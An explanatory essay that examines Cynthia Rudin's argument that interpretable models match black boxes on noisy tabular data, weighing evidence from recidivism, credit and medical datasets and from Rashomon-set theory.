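# Cynthia Rudin's claim that the accuracy-interpretability tradeoff is largely a myth

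## What does Rudin claim, and what does she leave open?

Cynthia Rudin, a professor of computer science at Duke University, designs machine-learning models that people can read and check. Since 2018 she has argued that such models usually predict as well as far more complicated ones, at least on the kind of data that banks, courts and hospitals keep in tables.

### The terms, with a loan as the example

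Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default on a loan. It has a table of past borrowers, with one row per person. The columns record the months since the borrower opened her first credit account, the percentage of her accounts on which she never fell behind, the number of credit inquiries in the last six months, and whether she defaulted. This is tabular data, and the columns the bank predicts from are called features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask that each feature be a meaningful predictor on its own, like a count of missed payments rather than a single pixel of a photograph.

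An algorithm uses the table to produce a model, meaning a formula that turns a new applicant's row into a prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sketches a loan model that refuses anyone who has at least four bad past accounts, or a short credit history plus one bad account, or a recent missed payment plus a high share of troubled accounts. A loan officer could apply it by hand. The model is interpretable, meaning its designer has restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. It is also sparse, meaning it has few terms, rules or features. An additive model is usually larger. It has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights, so the officer can still see how many points the applicant lost for a short credit history.

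Boosted trees, a standard strong method for tabular data, add up many small decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions), each fitted to the errors of those before it. The sum is a black box because nobody can hold several hundred trees in mind. Rudin also calls a formula a black box if its owner keeps it secret, even if it is simple. She thinks COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest, is a black box only because it is secret. Secrecy doesn't make a formula more accurate, so the dispute over accuracy is about complexity.

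The accuracy-interpretability tradeoff is the supposed rule that a model must lose accuracy on new cases to become easier to understand. Here, the new cases are new applicants. Accuracy can be measured by the share of correct predictions or by the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the old table, the best of all models is always at least as accurate as the best readable model, because the readable models are included in the search. This may not hold for new applicants, because a flexible enough model also fits chance patterns in the old table that will not recur.

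### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the rule its classic statement in an essay on the "two cultures" of statistical modeling: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (Breiman, 2001). He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. His evidence came largely from decision trees. Random forests, which take a majority vote of many trees grown with some randomness, made fewer errors than single trees on all ten datasets he tested. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognizing letters of the alphabet and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

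Fifteen years later DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, built a funding program on the same idea. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The next day the program's manager illustrated this for applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), with a plot of families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning (neural networks of many layers) was high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees were the reverse.

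Rudin reprinted DARPA's chart in her 2018 paper with a caption calling it fictional, and in slides for a later talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she called it "phony baloney". She objects that the chart wasn't generated from data and that neither axis has units. But DARPA didn't present it as data. Gunning labels the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the chart a "notional graph" and say only that there "seems" to be a tension. Her objection therefore applies mostly to readers who mistook an illustration for a finding.

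Her second objection is stronger. Drawing such a chart honestly would require choosing which algorithms to compare, and she doubts that it is fair to set CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, against a deep-learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. This objection also applies to Breiman, because his single trees were CART trees. CART picks one split at a time, prunes the tree afterwards and never goes back to fix a bad early choice. Newer algorithms search for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size. On Monk 2, a classic test dataset, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with 16 leaves (end points) that gets 69.4% of new cases right and an optimized tree with nine leaves that gets 73.1%. So a weak CART tree does not prove that no good small tree exists. But this is only one illustrative dataset, and it doesn't show how optimized trees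 would have done on Breiman's ten.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made the same point to Breiman in a reply to the 2001 essay. Hoadley wrote that on his data all models with between 27 and 36 features performed the same. His large but readable scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. Only a count over many datasets could settle who is right.

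Rudin's third objection is that the chart seems to be based on running several algorithms once on a fixed dataset and comparing the scores. In real projects, she says, people go back and change the data.

DARPA and Rudin were also partly discussing different problems. DARPA's test problems were classifying events in multimedia data and controlling simulated autonomous vehicles. Rudin makes her claim most firmly about tabular data, and she grants that neural networks currently have the advantage on images, sound and text.

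### The wording from 2018 to 2026

The 2018 paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, contains the sentence people usually cite: "It is a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off". The word "necessarily" leaves room for a trade-off in some cases. Rudin wrote that the belief that more complex models are more accurate is "often not true", particularly for structured data with meaningful features. On such data, after preprocessing, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often show no significant advantage over logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) or short lists of rules. She allowed that some high-stakes application might require a complete black box, but said she had not yet encountered one.

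In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues write more bluntly that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" when one considers the whole process of turning data into knowledge, and that interpretable models have not proved less accurate on fixed datasets either. But they concede in the same passage that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, especially when they become extremely small.

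These two statements fit together only if sparsity and interpretability are different things, and for Rudin they are. Sparsity has an exact measure. Her group's tree and rule-list algorithms look for the model that minimizes

error on the past cases + λ × size of the model,

where size is, say, the number of rules and λ is the price of one more. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm keeps an extra rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Raise λ far enough and the model shrinks to nothing, with accuracy going the same way. Interpretability has no such dial. It depends on the field and on who has to use the model. A doctor who must memorize a score needs a handful of terms, whereas a lender might prefer several small models, one for length of credit and another for past defaults, whose results feed a final score. That assembly is less sparse than a five-line rule and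 arguably easier to make sense of. Her position, then, is that accuracy levels off while the model is still small enough for a person to follow.

In 2025 Rudin added a condition to the claim. She wrote that very sparse models perform similarly to complicated black boxes on most tabular problems "with noise in the outcomes". An outcome is noisy when it can differ between cases with identical recorded features. For example, two loan applicants may have the same data in the bank's table, but one loses her job and defaults while the other repays. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she includes additive models and optimized trees. She considers plain linear models often too simple, and knows of no model in criminal justice or health care where risk should rise or fall in a straight line with age.

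That is a smaller retreat than it seems from her position in 2018, when she gave logistic regression as one example of a simple model that performs about as well as complex ones. Preprocessing can divide age into bands, and a logistic regression on those bands is already an additive model whose curves are step functions.

Rudin's 2026 statements keep the new condition that the data be noisy. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of her April keynote to an analytics conference, paraphrases her as arguing that the tradeoff is "often simply wrong" in fields where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. In August she told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that it is "just not true" that black boxes are superior for many decisions about loans, criminal risk and health care, because data that noisy "can't support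 that level of complexity".

Rudin's claim has become both narrower and stronger. Her 2018 wording covers data with meaningful features and no noise, such as a table of insurance premiums that a company computes from a fixed tariff, but her 2025 wording excludes it. In 2021 she and her colleagues said that nobody had shown a general tradeoff, which leaves the burden of proof with those who say there is one. By 2025 she was saying that the tradeoff does not exist when outcomes are noisy, and that both mathematics and experiment make this clear.

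Rudin's claim is still vague in places. She puts no numbers on "most" and "similarly", and a difference of half a percentage point may be negligible to a researcher but worth a good deal of money to a bank. Her definition of interpretability is even vaguer. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with a single light constraint, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as debts rise. If anything on that spectrum counts, it is easy to find an interpretable model that matches the black box, and the claim has little content. The claim is worth testing when "interpretable" means something like her example of a model that fits on a sheet of paper.

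### One dataset or a whole project

Rudin makes two different claims when she calls the tradeoff a myth, and she bases both on the same piece of work. The first is that different methods score about the same on a fixed dataset. The second is that interpretability raises accuracy over a whole project, because people who can read a model notice what is wrong with the data.

In 2007 Rudin began working on the New York City power grid, where her team had to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data going back to the nineteenth century. Dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 ways, and the first attempt to match cables to manholes worked for only about half of the cable records. On a fixed version of the data, Rudin reports, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. In her 2025 account, boosting and support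 vector machines (another complex method of the time) did no better than logistic regression, whatever the team tried.

The gains came from reprocessing the data. The team could show its logistic regression models to the power company's engineers, whose comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Some problems in such records are hard to detect from a score alone. For example, a high share of neutral cables in a manhole often meant that crews had replaced cables after an earlier accident, so it did not necessarily predict a new one. After several rounds of correction, the most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models with meaningful features.

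Rudin tells the story more strongly now than she did at first. In the interview with Scallan, she says her early black box was "a disaster" whose repair suggestions made no sense, and that the simple models ended up far more accurate than the black boxes had ever been. This need not contradict the 1% figure. If the simple models used corrected data and the early black boxes did not, the comparison measures the effect of correcting the data. She doesn't say how much accuracy improved, and no second team worked on the same records using only black boxes. The case therefore makes the second claim plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

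The two claims also support different decisions. Suppose the bank builds an additive model, shows it to its loan officers and learns that one branch has been entering incomes in the wrong column. The bank could then fix the table, train boosted trees on it and use those instead. The second claim is therefore a reason to build a readable model during development, but only the first, that boosted trees would be barely more accurate even on clean data, is a reason to deploy it.

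### What Rudin wants regulators to do

If the first claim holds, a bank that uses boosted trees to refuse loans gives applicants decisions nobody can follow, without gaining any accuracy. In 2018, Rudin used this reasoning to propose two possible rules. The stricter one would bar organizations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers would be held responsible, and marketing a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists might count as false advertising. She expected the rule to exclude commercial scores for predicting rearrest, and possibly credit scores. She suggested paying developers a lump sum to replace lost license fees and releasing their models to the public. She also conceded that too broad a rule could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

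Rudin's milder proposal would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This proposal depends much less on her being right about the tradeoff. The strict rule has no effect where black boxes are more accurate, and someone has to decide how close a score must be to count as "the same", a margin Rudin does not give. Reported figures would at least show a regulator how much accuracy each choice of margin would give up. However, the figures would be only as reliable as the effort put into the interpretable methods. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep organizations careful, but in the same paper she complains that researchers tune rival methods badly to make their own look better. A company with a black box to sell would have the same motive.

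## What do the criminal justice, credit and medical datasets show?

Rudin's best-documented evidence comes from criminal justice, where her own group has published scores for simple and complex models on the same people. Her evidence from credit and medicine is thinner.

### COMPAS against a list of three rules

In 2013 and 2014, Broward County, Florida, ran COMPAS on people awaiting trial, and the news organization ProPublica later published the records. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, used 6,907 of these records to predict who would face a new charge within two years. About 46% did.

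The team wrote an algorithm called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules. Rudin's 2018 paper prints this one for Broward County:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
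4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first line that fits the person. A 22-year-old with two prior offenses fits the second line, and a 30-year-old with the same record fits only the last. The list uses only age, sex and number of prior offenses, whereas COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

To compare the rule list with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues split the records ten ways, each time building a list on about 6,200 people and testing it on the remaining 690 or so. Most of these lists differ slightly from the printed one, with ages 21 to 22 in the second rule. The lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference of three or four people in a test group of 690. Neither method is very accurate, since predicting no new charge for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. Rudin adds that the two methods have similar rates of false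 alarms and missed arrests.

Like Rudin's other sparse methods, CORELS minimizes error plus λ times the model's size, which it measures by the number of rules. At λ = 0.01, a fourth rule would have to prevent about 62 mistakes among 6,200 people to be included. The tested lists used λ = 0.005, so each rule had to prevent about 31.

Finding the minimum is hard because there are so many possible lists. For the Broward data, CORELS had about 122 conditions to work with, such as "18 to 20 and male", and there are almost 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of them. CORELS avoids checking every list by building them one rule at a time. It adds up the mistakes made by an unfinished list's rules and the penalty for having those rules, a total that can't fall as the list gets longer. If the total is already worse than that of the best finished list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list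 and every list that starts with it. When several lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the best. Once it has nothing left to check, it has proved that no other list made from these conditions has a lower total on the past cases. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute for Broward County. The proof doesn't cover new cases, so the test on held-out people still matters.

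One objection is that COMPAS is a weak baseline. Rudin writes that experts designed it from surveys, without using a standard machine-learning algorithm. The comparison also used the scores Broward County had on file, including any data-entry mistakes. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. So the result is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show that three rules can match boosted trees.

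Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists were as accurate as random forests, both on the Broward County data and on New York police records of whether a frisked person had a weapon. But for most of the Broward analysis they reduced each person to 13 yes-or-no features, which limited how much more accurate a random forest could be.

### Tests against random forests and boosted trees

Criminologists disagreed about the tradeoff before Rudin's group studied it. In 2013 Richard Berk and Justin Bleich claimed substantial gains in accuracy from machine learning, while Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden found no real advantage over logistic regression. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), Zeng, Ustun and Rudin tested nine methods on data about 33,796 people who left prison in 15 US states in 1994. They predicted six outcomes over the next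 three years, ranging from any arrest to an arrest for murder or manslaughter, and kept a third of the data for testing.

Their readable method, SLIM, produces a scoring system, a short table of whole-number points to add up. Each table could have at most eight items, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The table for predicting rearrest for any offense adds 2 points for release at age 18 to 24, 2 for five or more prior arrests and 1 for a prior misdemeanor arrest. It subtracts 1 point for having no prior arrests and 1 for being 40 or older at release. Anyone with more than 1 point is classed as likely to be rearrested. On the test data, the table flagged 76.6% of the people who were arrested again and 44.5% of those who were not.

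On five of the six outcomes, SLIM's AUC was within 0.02 of that of boosted trees. For any arrest it scored 0.72 against 0.73, and for sexual violence both scored 0.70. The exception was murder and manslaughter, where SLIM scored 0.62 and boosted trees 0.70. Only 0.7% of the sample, or roughly 240 people, had such an arrest, with about 80 of them in the test set, so the estimate is rough. Still, a gap of 0.08 is large, and it came on the most serious outcome.

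The random forest's results are harder to interpret. Its AUC was 0.73 for any arrest but 0.54 for sexual violence and 0.50, no better than guessing, for murder and manslaughter. Zeng and colleagues calculated each AUC from the yes-or-no predictions of 19 models, each trained with a different penalty for missing an arrest. They didn't use the ranking a forest can produce from the share of its trees that vote yes. A forest that always predicts "no" therefore gets 0.50 even if its votes contain useful information. This makes boosted trees a more informative comparison here.

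Zeng and colleagues had also converted every feature into yes-or-no form, for example "five or more prior arrests". This helps a points table by letting risk rise in steps, but it could hold back methods that find their own cutoffs. They checked for this by restoring the original numbers. Most methods performed about the same, although one complex method, a support vector machine, improved by 7.7% on murder and manslaughter.

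Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, ran a larger test, again with Rudin as an author. They used 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky, and predicted six kinds of crime over six months and over two years. Their black boxes included random forests and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. The readable models ranged from very small to fairly large:

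- RiskSLIM, a successor to SLIM, makes points tables that give a probability instead of a yes or no.
- "Additive stumps" is an additive model whose curves are step functions, limited to 15 features.
- The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that can use every feature and also some pairs of features.

The table shows AUCs for the broadest outcome in each dataset, plus the outcome on which SLIM did worst. The column for additive models gives the EBM's score.

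| Data and outcome | People | Boosted trees | Random forest | Additive model | Scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states, any arrest in three years (Zeng and colleagues) | 33,796 | 0.73 | 0.73 | not tested | 0.72 |
| 15 states, murder or manslaughter (Zeng and colleagues) | 33,796 | 0.70 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.62 |
| Broward, any charge in two years (Wang and colleagues) | 1,954 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.624 |
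| Kentucky, any convicted charge in two years (Wang and colleagues) | about 250,000 | 0.759 | 0.753 | 0.751 | 0.708 |

In Broward County, the EBM beat XGBoost on four of the six two-year outcomes. These leads mean little, because scores varied by two to five points from one part of the data to another. COMPAS scored 0.631 on the general outcome, below both black boxes and slightly above RiskSLIM. Ordinary logistic regression scored highest, at 0.670. Wang and colleagues counted it among the uninterpretable methods because it can have too many terms to follow.

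The results are clearer in Kentucky's larger sample. XGBoost came first on all twelve outcomes, ahead of the best interpretable model by 0.4 to 1.5 points of AUC. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best interpretable models perform "approximately as well", which fairly describes the size of the gap, though the black box was ahead every time. For general crime over two years, given 1,000 pairs of people in which one reoffended and the other did not, XGBoost would rank about 759 pairs correctly and the EBM about 751.

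RiskSLIM would rank about 708 correctly, and its Kentucky table shows why. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, counting only arrests that led to a conviction. It then converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)).

Someone with four prior arrests gets 2 points, so the exponent is zero and the risk is 50%. A fifth arrest raises the total to 3 points and the risk to 73.1%. Someone with zero or one prior arrest has a risk of 11.9%. The table uses only prior arrests, not age or anything else in the file. Since there are only four possible totals, many people get the same score, and each tied pair counts as half a correct ranking.

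Across the twelve Kentucky outcomes, RiskSLIM trailed XGBoost by 2.7 to 6.9 points of AUC. On the general two-year outcome, it scored slightly below the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published points table that Kentucky's courts already used, which scored 0.711. The additive stumps model for that outcome scored 0.748, with 28 steps drawn from about 15 features, few enough to print as a table on one page. Over all twelve outcomes, additive stumps trailed XGBoost by 0.9 to 2.3 points. So in Kentucky, a model that fits on one page loses one or two points of AUC, and one that fits on an index card loses several more. This agrees with Rudin's concession that accuracy falls when models become extremely small, but not with her looser statements that very sparse models do as well as black boxes.

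The tuning could have shifted these gaps a little in either direction. For Kentucky, Wang and colleagues tried only six settings of XGBoost, with 100 or 150 trees, and a single setting of the EBM because it was slow to train. The same test run by a team with no stake in the readable methods would be useful.

The choice of training data mattered more than the choice between XGBoost and an additive model (EBM). Wang and colleagues tested both models in Broward County, using only the features its data shares with Kentucky's. XGBoost scored 0.659 when trained in Broward and 0.617 when trained in Kentucky, while the EBM fell from 0.663 to 0.612. When trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, the EBM scored 0.704 and XGBoost 0.689. A court that uses a black box trained in another state could easily lose more accuracy than it would by fitting an interpretable model to its own records.

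### Credit scores

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition with data on about 10,000 credit applicants. It told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. The entry won the FICO Recognition Prize, which was separate from the contest's first prize.

Rudin treats the competition as a clear example of people believing in a tradeoff that didn't exist. She reports "no performance difference" between interpretable models and explained black boxes on the FICO data, but gives no scores with that statement, so a reader can't tell whether the difference was a tenth of a point or a whole one. A prize doesn't show the size of the difference either, because the contest was about explanation. In her 2025 essay, she cites two 2022 papers she wrote with Chaofan Chen, Jiachang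 Liu and others as showing a similar lack of tradeoff on newer FICO data, but again gives no figures.

Bruce Hoadley's report that his scorecard slightly beat a neural network is useful because he worked at Fair Isaac, independently of Rudin. To find what the scorecard might be missing, he also added small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, in case a feature meant something different in each group. None of them improved the test results, and he began calling the model the "Fat Scorecard".

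This is better evidence than the FICO prize, because Hoadley tried hard to beat his own readable model. But it comes from one company's private dataset and one neural network from 2001 or earlier, and the passages Rudin quotes include no test of boosted trees. Fair Isaac also made its money from scorecards. A scorecard with around 30 features is readable in the same way as an additive model, so Hoadley's result is weak evidence about models that fit on an index card.

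### Medical scores

Doctors have added up risk points for decades, usually with tables they designed by hand. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before he used RiskSLIM to help. The resulting table screens adults for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. RiskSLIM also produced 2HELPS2B, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizure from a brain-wave recording.

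Such scores show that an optimizer can produce something doctors can use at the bedside. To be evidence about the tradeoff, they must be compared with a strong black box on the same patients, and Rudin's 2018 and 2025 papers report no such comparison for these two scores. Her 2025 essay says that well-optimized scorecards can match black boxes in many applications. Its citations include a 2023 study by Chloe Zhu and colleagues of the risk of death in intensive care, and a study that detects cognitive disorders from the way patients draw a clock. Rudin co-wrote both studies, and the essay gives no performance figures from either. As with COMPAS, the choice of comparison model matters, because a new intensive-care score could be more accurate than the hand-built scores hospitals already use and still be less accurate than boosted trees.

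Rudin also cites work led by Narges Razavian on predicting type 2 diabetes from insurance claims, as an example of logistic regression doing as well as deep neural networks on medical records. This is evidence against the need for deep networks, but whether it supports interpretable models depends on how many terms the regression had, because Wang and colleagues do not consider a long regression interpretable.

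### What the three fields have in common

In each of these fields, people had extracted much of the useful information from the raw records before any algorithm ran. They had turned police files into counts of prior arrests, and years of bank statements into counts of missed payments. With counts like these in the data, a rule such as "more than three prior offenses" captures much of what is predictable, which leaves less room for a complex model to do better.

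The outcomes are also uncertain, which tends to favor simple models. Even XGBoost, the best model on the Kentucky data, ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order when predicting general crime over two years.

Some of that uncertainty comes from gaps in the records rather than from the people themselves. The 1994 prison data that Zeng and colleagues used had no information on employment history or family, and almost none on schooling. Fewer than 14% of prisoners had a valid entry for drug treatment, so the team left that variable out. A complex model can't use information that was never recorded, so similar accuracy between simple and complex models on these data doesn't show that their accuracy would remain similar with more detailed records.

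The results may also depend on sample size. With fewer than 2,000 people in Broward County, no method consistently performed best. With about 250,000 in Kentucky, XGBoost performed best every time, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger sample may be why complex methods did slightly better there. A bank with millions of borrowers has far more data than either place, so it would have to run its own comparison to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

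## Why might simple models match complex ones, and when does she say they do not?

Rudin told Scallan that she turned to mathematics because a proof is harder to argue with than an experiment. Her group argues that noisy outcomes leave many models about equally accurate, and that with so many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

### The set of good models

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, demonstrate it with data from the FICO competition. A readable two-layer additive model had an AUC of 0.806, logistic regression 0.801, an eight-layer neural network 0.792 and boosted trees 0.789. Each score varied by two or three points across ten test portions, so the order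 means little. The scores support Rudin's statement that interpretable models lost no accuracy in that competition. But the models relied on different information. When the team scrambled one feature, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, prediction loss rose by 18% for boosted trees and by 1% for the additive model.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, a paper they published in 2022 under another title, define the effect so that it can be measured. Take a class F of models, such as all decision trees of a given depth. Let L(f) be the share of past cases that model f gets wrong, and choose a small margin θ. Then

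Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F.

If the best tree is wrong on 30% of past cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 31%. If 1,000 out of 100,000 trees are in the set, the Rashomon ratio is 1%.

### How noise favors simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, begin with the variance of the loss, where each wrong prediction counts as 1 and each right one as 0. A model with error rate e has variance e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% gives 0.09. Randomly flipping 20% of the outcomes raises that model's error rate to 26% and its variance to 0.192. They prove that variance rises with the flipping rate as long as the rate stays below one half and the model class contains a model clearly better than guessing.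 They prove similar results for noise that affects some groups more than others.

Noise also makes test scores less precise. If a model gets a share p of n test cases right, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 test cases, that is 1.45 points at 70% accuracy and 0.31 points at 99%. A one-point gap is less than one standard error in the noisy problem and about three in the clean one.

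Comparing two models case by case is more precise, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the models disagree on 90 of the 1,000 people, and one classifies 50 of them correctly while the other classifies 40 correctly. The better model leads by ten people, or one percentage point, with a standard error of about 9.5 people. Testing the models on two separate samples of 1,000 would roughly double the standard error. Even with the case-by-case comparison, a one-point lead on this sample could easily be luck.

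Semenova, Chen and colleagues then prove a limit on overfitting, meaning how much worse a model does on new cases than on the cases used to build it. For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose true error is close to the best satisfies

error on new cases − error on past cases ≤ (2/3n) log(M/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(M/δ)),

where n is the number of past cases, M is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 past cases, a million good models and δ = 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.192 raises the limit from about 6.6 points to 9.2.

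A higher limit doesn't prove that overfitting gets worse, so they also ran experiments. On four datasets, flipping more outcomes widened the gap between accuracy on training cases and accuracy on held-out cases for trees of a fixed depth. When they chose the depth by testing on held-out cases, as a careful analyst would, the best trees became shallower. The best boosted models also used fewer trees.

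When the analyst moves to shallower trees, a larger share of the available models is good. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove this for complete trees on yes-or-no features. Adding a level multiplies the number of possible trees by more than the number of good ones, so the share of good trees, called the Rashomon ratio, falls. The proof assumes that some features are too weak to produce a good tree on their own, and that in every good tree, the right predictions in each leaf outnumber the wrong ones by at least a share θ of the whole dataset. With θ at 1%, no tree of depth seven can meet the second condition, because each of its 128 leaves would need at least 1% of the cases. The evidence for deeper trees is therefore experimental. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees gained levels or linear models gained features.

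In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues calculate how much simplification to expect from noise. Flipping a share ρ of outcomes changes an error rate e into ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. This shrinks the gap between any two models' error rates by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so 20% noise turns a two-point gap into 1.2 points. For methods that minimize error + λ × size, training on the noisy outcomes is equivalent to training on the cleaner ones with a larger size penalty, λ/(1 − 2ρ). With 20% noise and λ = 0.01, an extra rule must remove 1.67 percentage points of error on the cleaner data instead of one.

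The best model on noisy data is therefore either as large as before or smaller. If it is smaller, Boner and colleagues also prove that it is less accurate on the cleaner outcomes. So noise reduces the advantage of a larger model without necessarily eliminating it. Their result averages over all possible patterns of flips and assumes that everyone's outcome has the same chance of flipping. That assumption doesn't hold for rearrest, since some people's futures are much harder to predict than others'.

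### From many good models to a simple one

A large Rashomon set might still contain only complicated models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr first consider an artificial case where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly as good as the best, a sample of 526 models is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are that good, the sample must contain 5,156.

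The ratios they estimated on real data are far smaller. For trees of depth seven, they call a ratio of around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent large. At those ratios, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include one from the set, so the argument needs another reason to expect one there.

Simple models may match complex ones because they can imitate them. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within distance r, where distance measures how much their predictions differ, and the loss changes smoothly as predictions change. Then each ball of radius r that fits inside the Rashomon set, the set of good models, contains a simple model. Balls that don't overlap contain different simple models, so there are at least as many good simple models as non-overlapping balls that fit in the set. If the set is too small to hold even one ball, this argument doesn't guarantee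 that a good simple model exists.

Both assumptions can fail. If the outcome follows a complicated formula exactly, as with an insurer's fixed tariff, there may be very few good models, none of them simple. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues use this to explain why a simple model that has to copy a black box's predictions usually loses accuracy. The black box always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so there is no noise to obscure the difference between the two models. But a large Rashomon set doesn't strictly require noise. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little noise, because the digits are easy to tell apart.

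The proof also doesn't produce the simple model. Finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In practice, Rudin's group often succeeds. One of its algorithms found a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds, and the tree's accuracy, about 72%, matched that of boosted trees. Boner and colleagues list eight recidivism and credit datasets on which trees with four to ten leaves match black-box accuracy, including a nine-leaf tree for Broward County and a five-leaf tree for FICO. These trees are better evidence that simple models exist than the theorems are, because the theorems depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

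### What the theorems leave open

Rudin told Scallan that her group has shown "under very general conditions" that simple models perform as well as complex ones when there is noise. The papers prove less than that. Semenova, Chen and colleagues say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The results also don't combine into a single proof. The noise theorems use a loss that counts mistakes, which jumps when a prediction crosses the cutoff between yes and no. But the argument about balls needs a loss that changes smoothly.

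More data also weakens the argument. In the overfitting example, going from 1,000 past cases to 100,000 lowers the limit from 9.2 points to about 0.8, even though the noise is unchanged. In the case-by-case comparison, with 100,000 test cases and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.1 points, so a one-point lead would be clear. This fits the Kentucky results, where boosted trees held a small lead on all twelve outcomes. In her 2025 essay, Rudin says that complex neural networks haven't made progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Her theorems support that claim much more strongly for small samples than for very large ones.

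Whether two models count as "equally good" also depends on the margin. Semenova, Rudin and Parr set θ at five percentage points when they measured 38 datasets. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five standard methods scored within about five points of one another in training. They therefore suggest running several ordinary methods first and looking for a simple model if the scores are close. This is useful advice, but a five-point margin is too wide to show whether a lender would lose one point of accuracy by switching to a simple model. Two models may also differ in accuracy even when the difference can't be detected in a sample.

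### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from prisons in Catalonia to measure how often this happens. They labeled 17,542 releases by whether the person returned to prison on a new sentence within five years, and tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

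A two-author study compared SLIM, the method from Rudin's group that produces points tables, with CatBoost, a version of boosted trees. SLIM's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people who returned and on people who didn't, was 70.0%, against 70.7% for CatBoost. Neither author belongs to Rudin's group, so the result is independent support for her claim.

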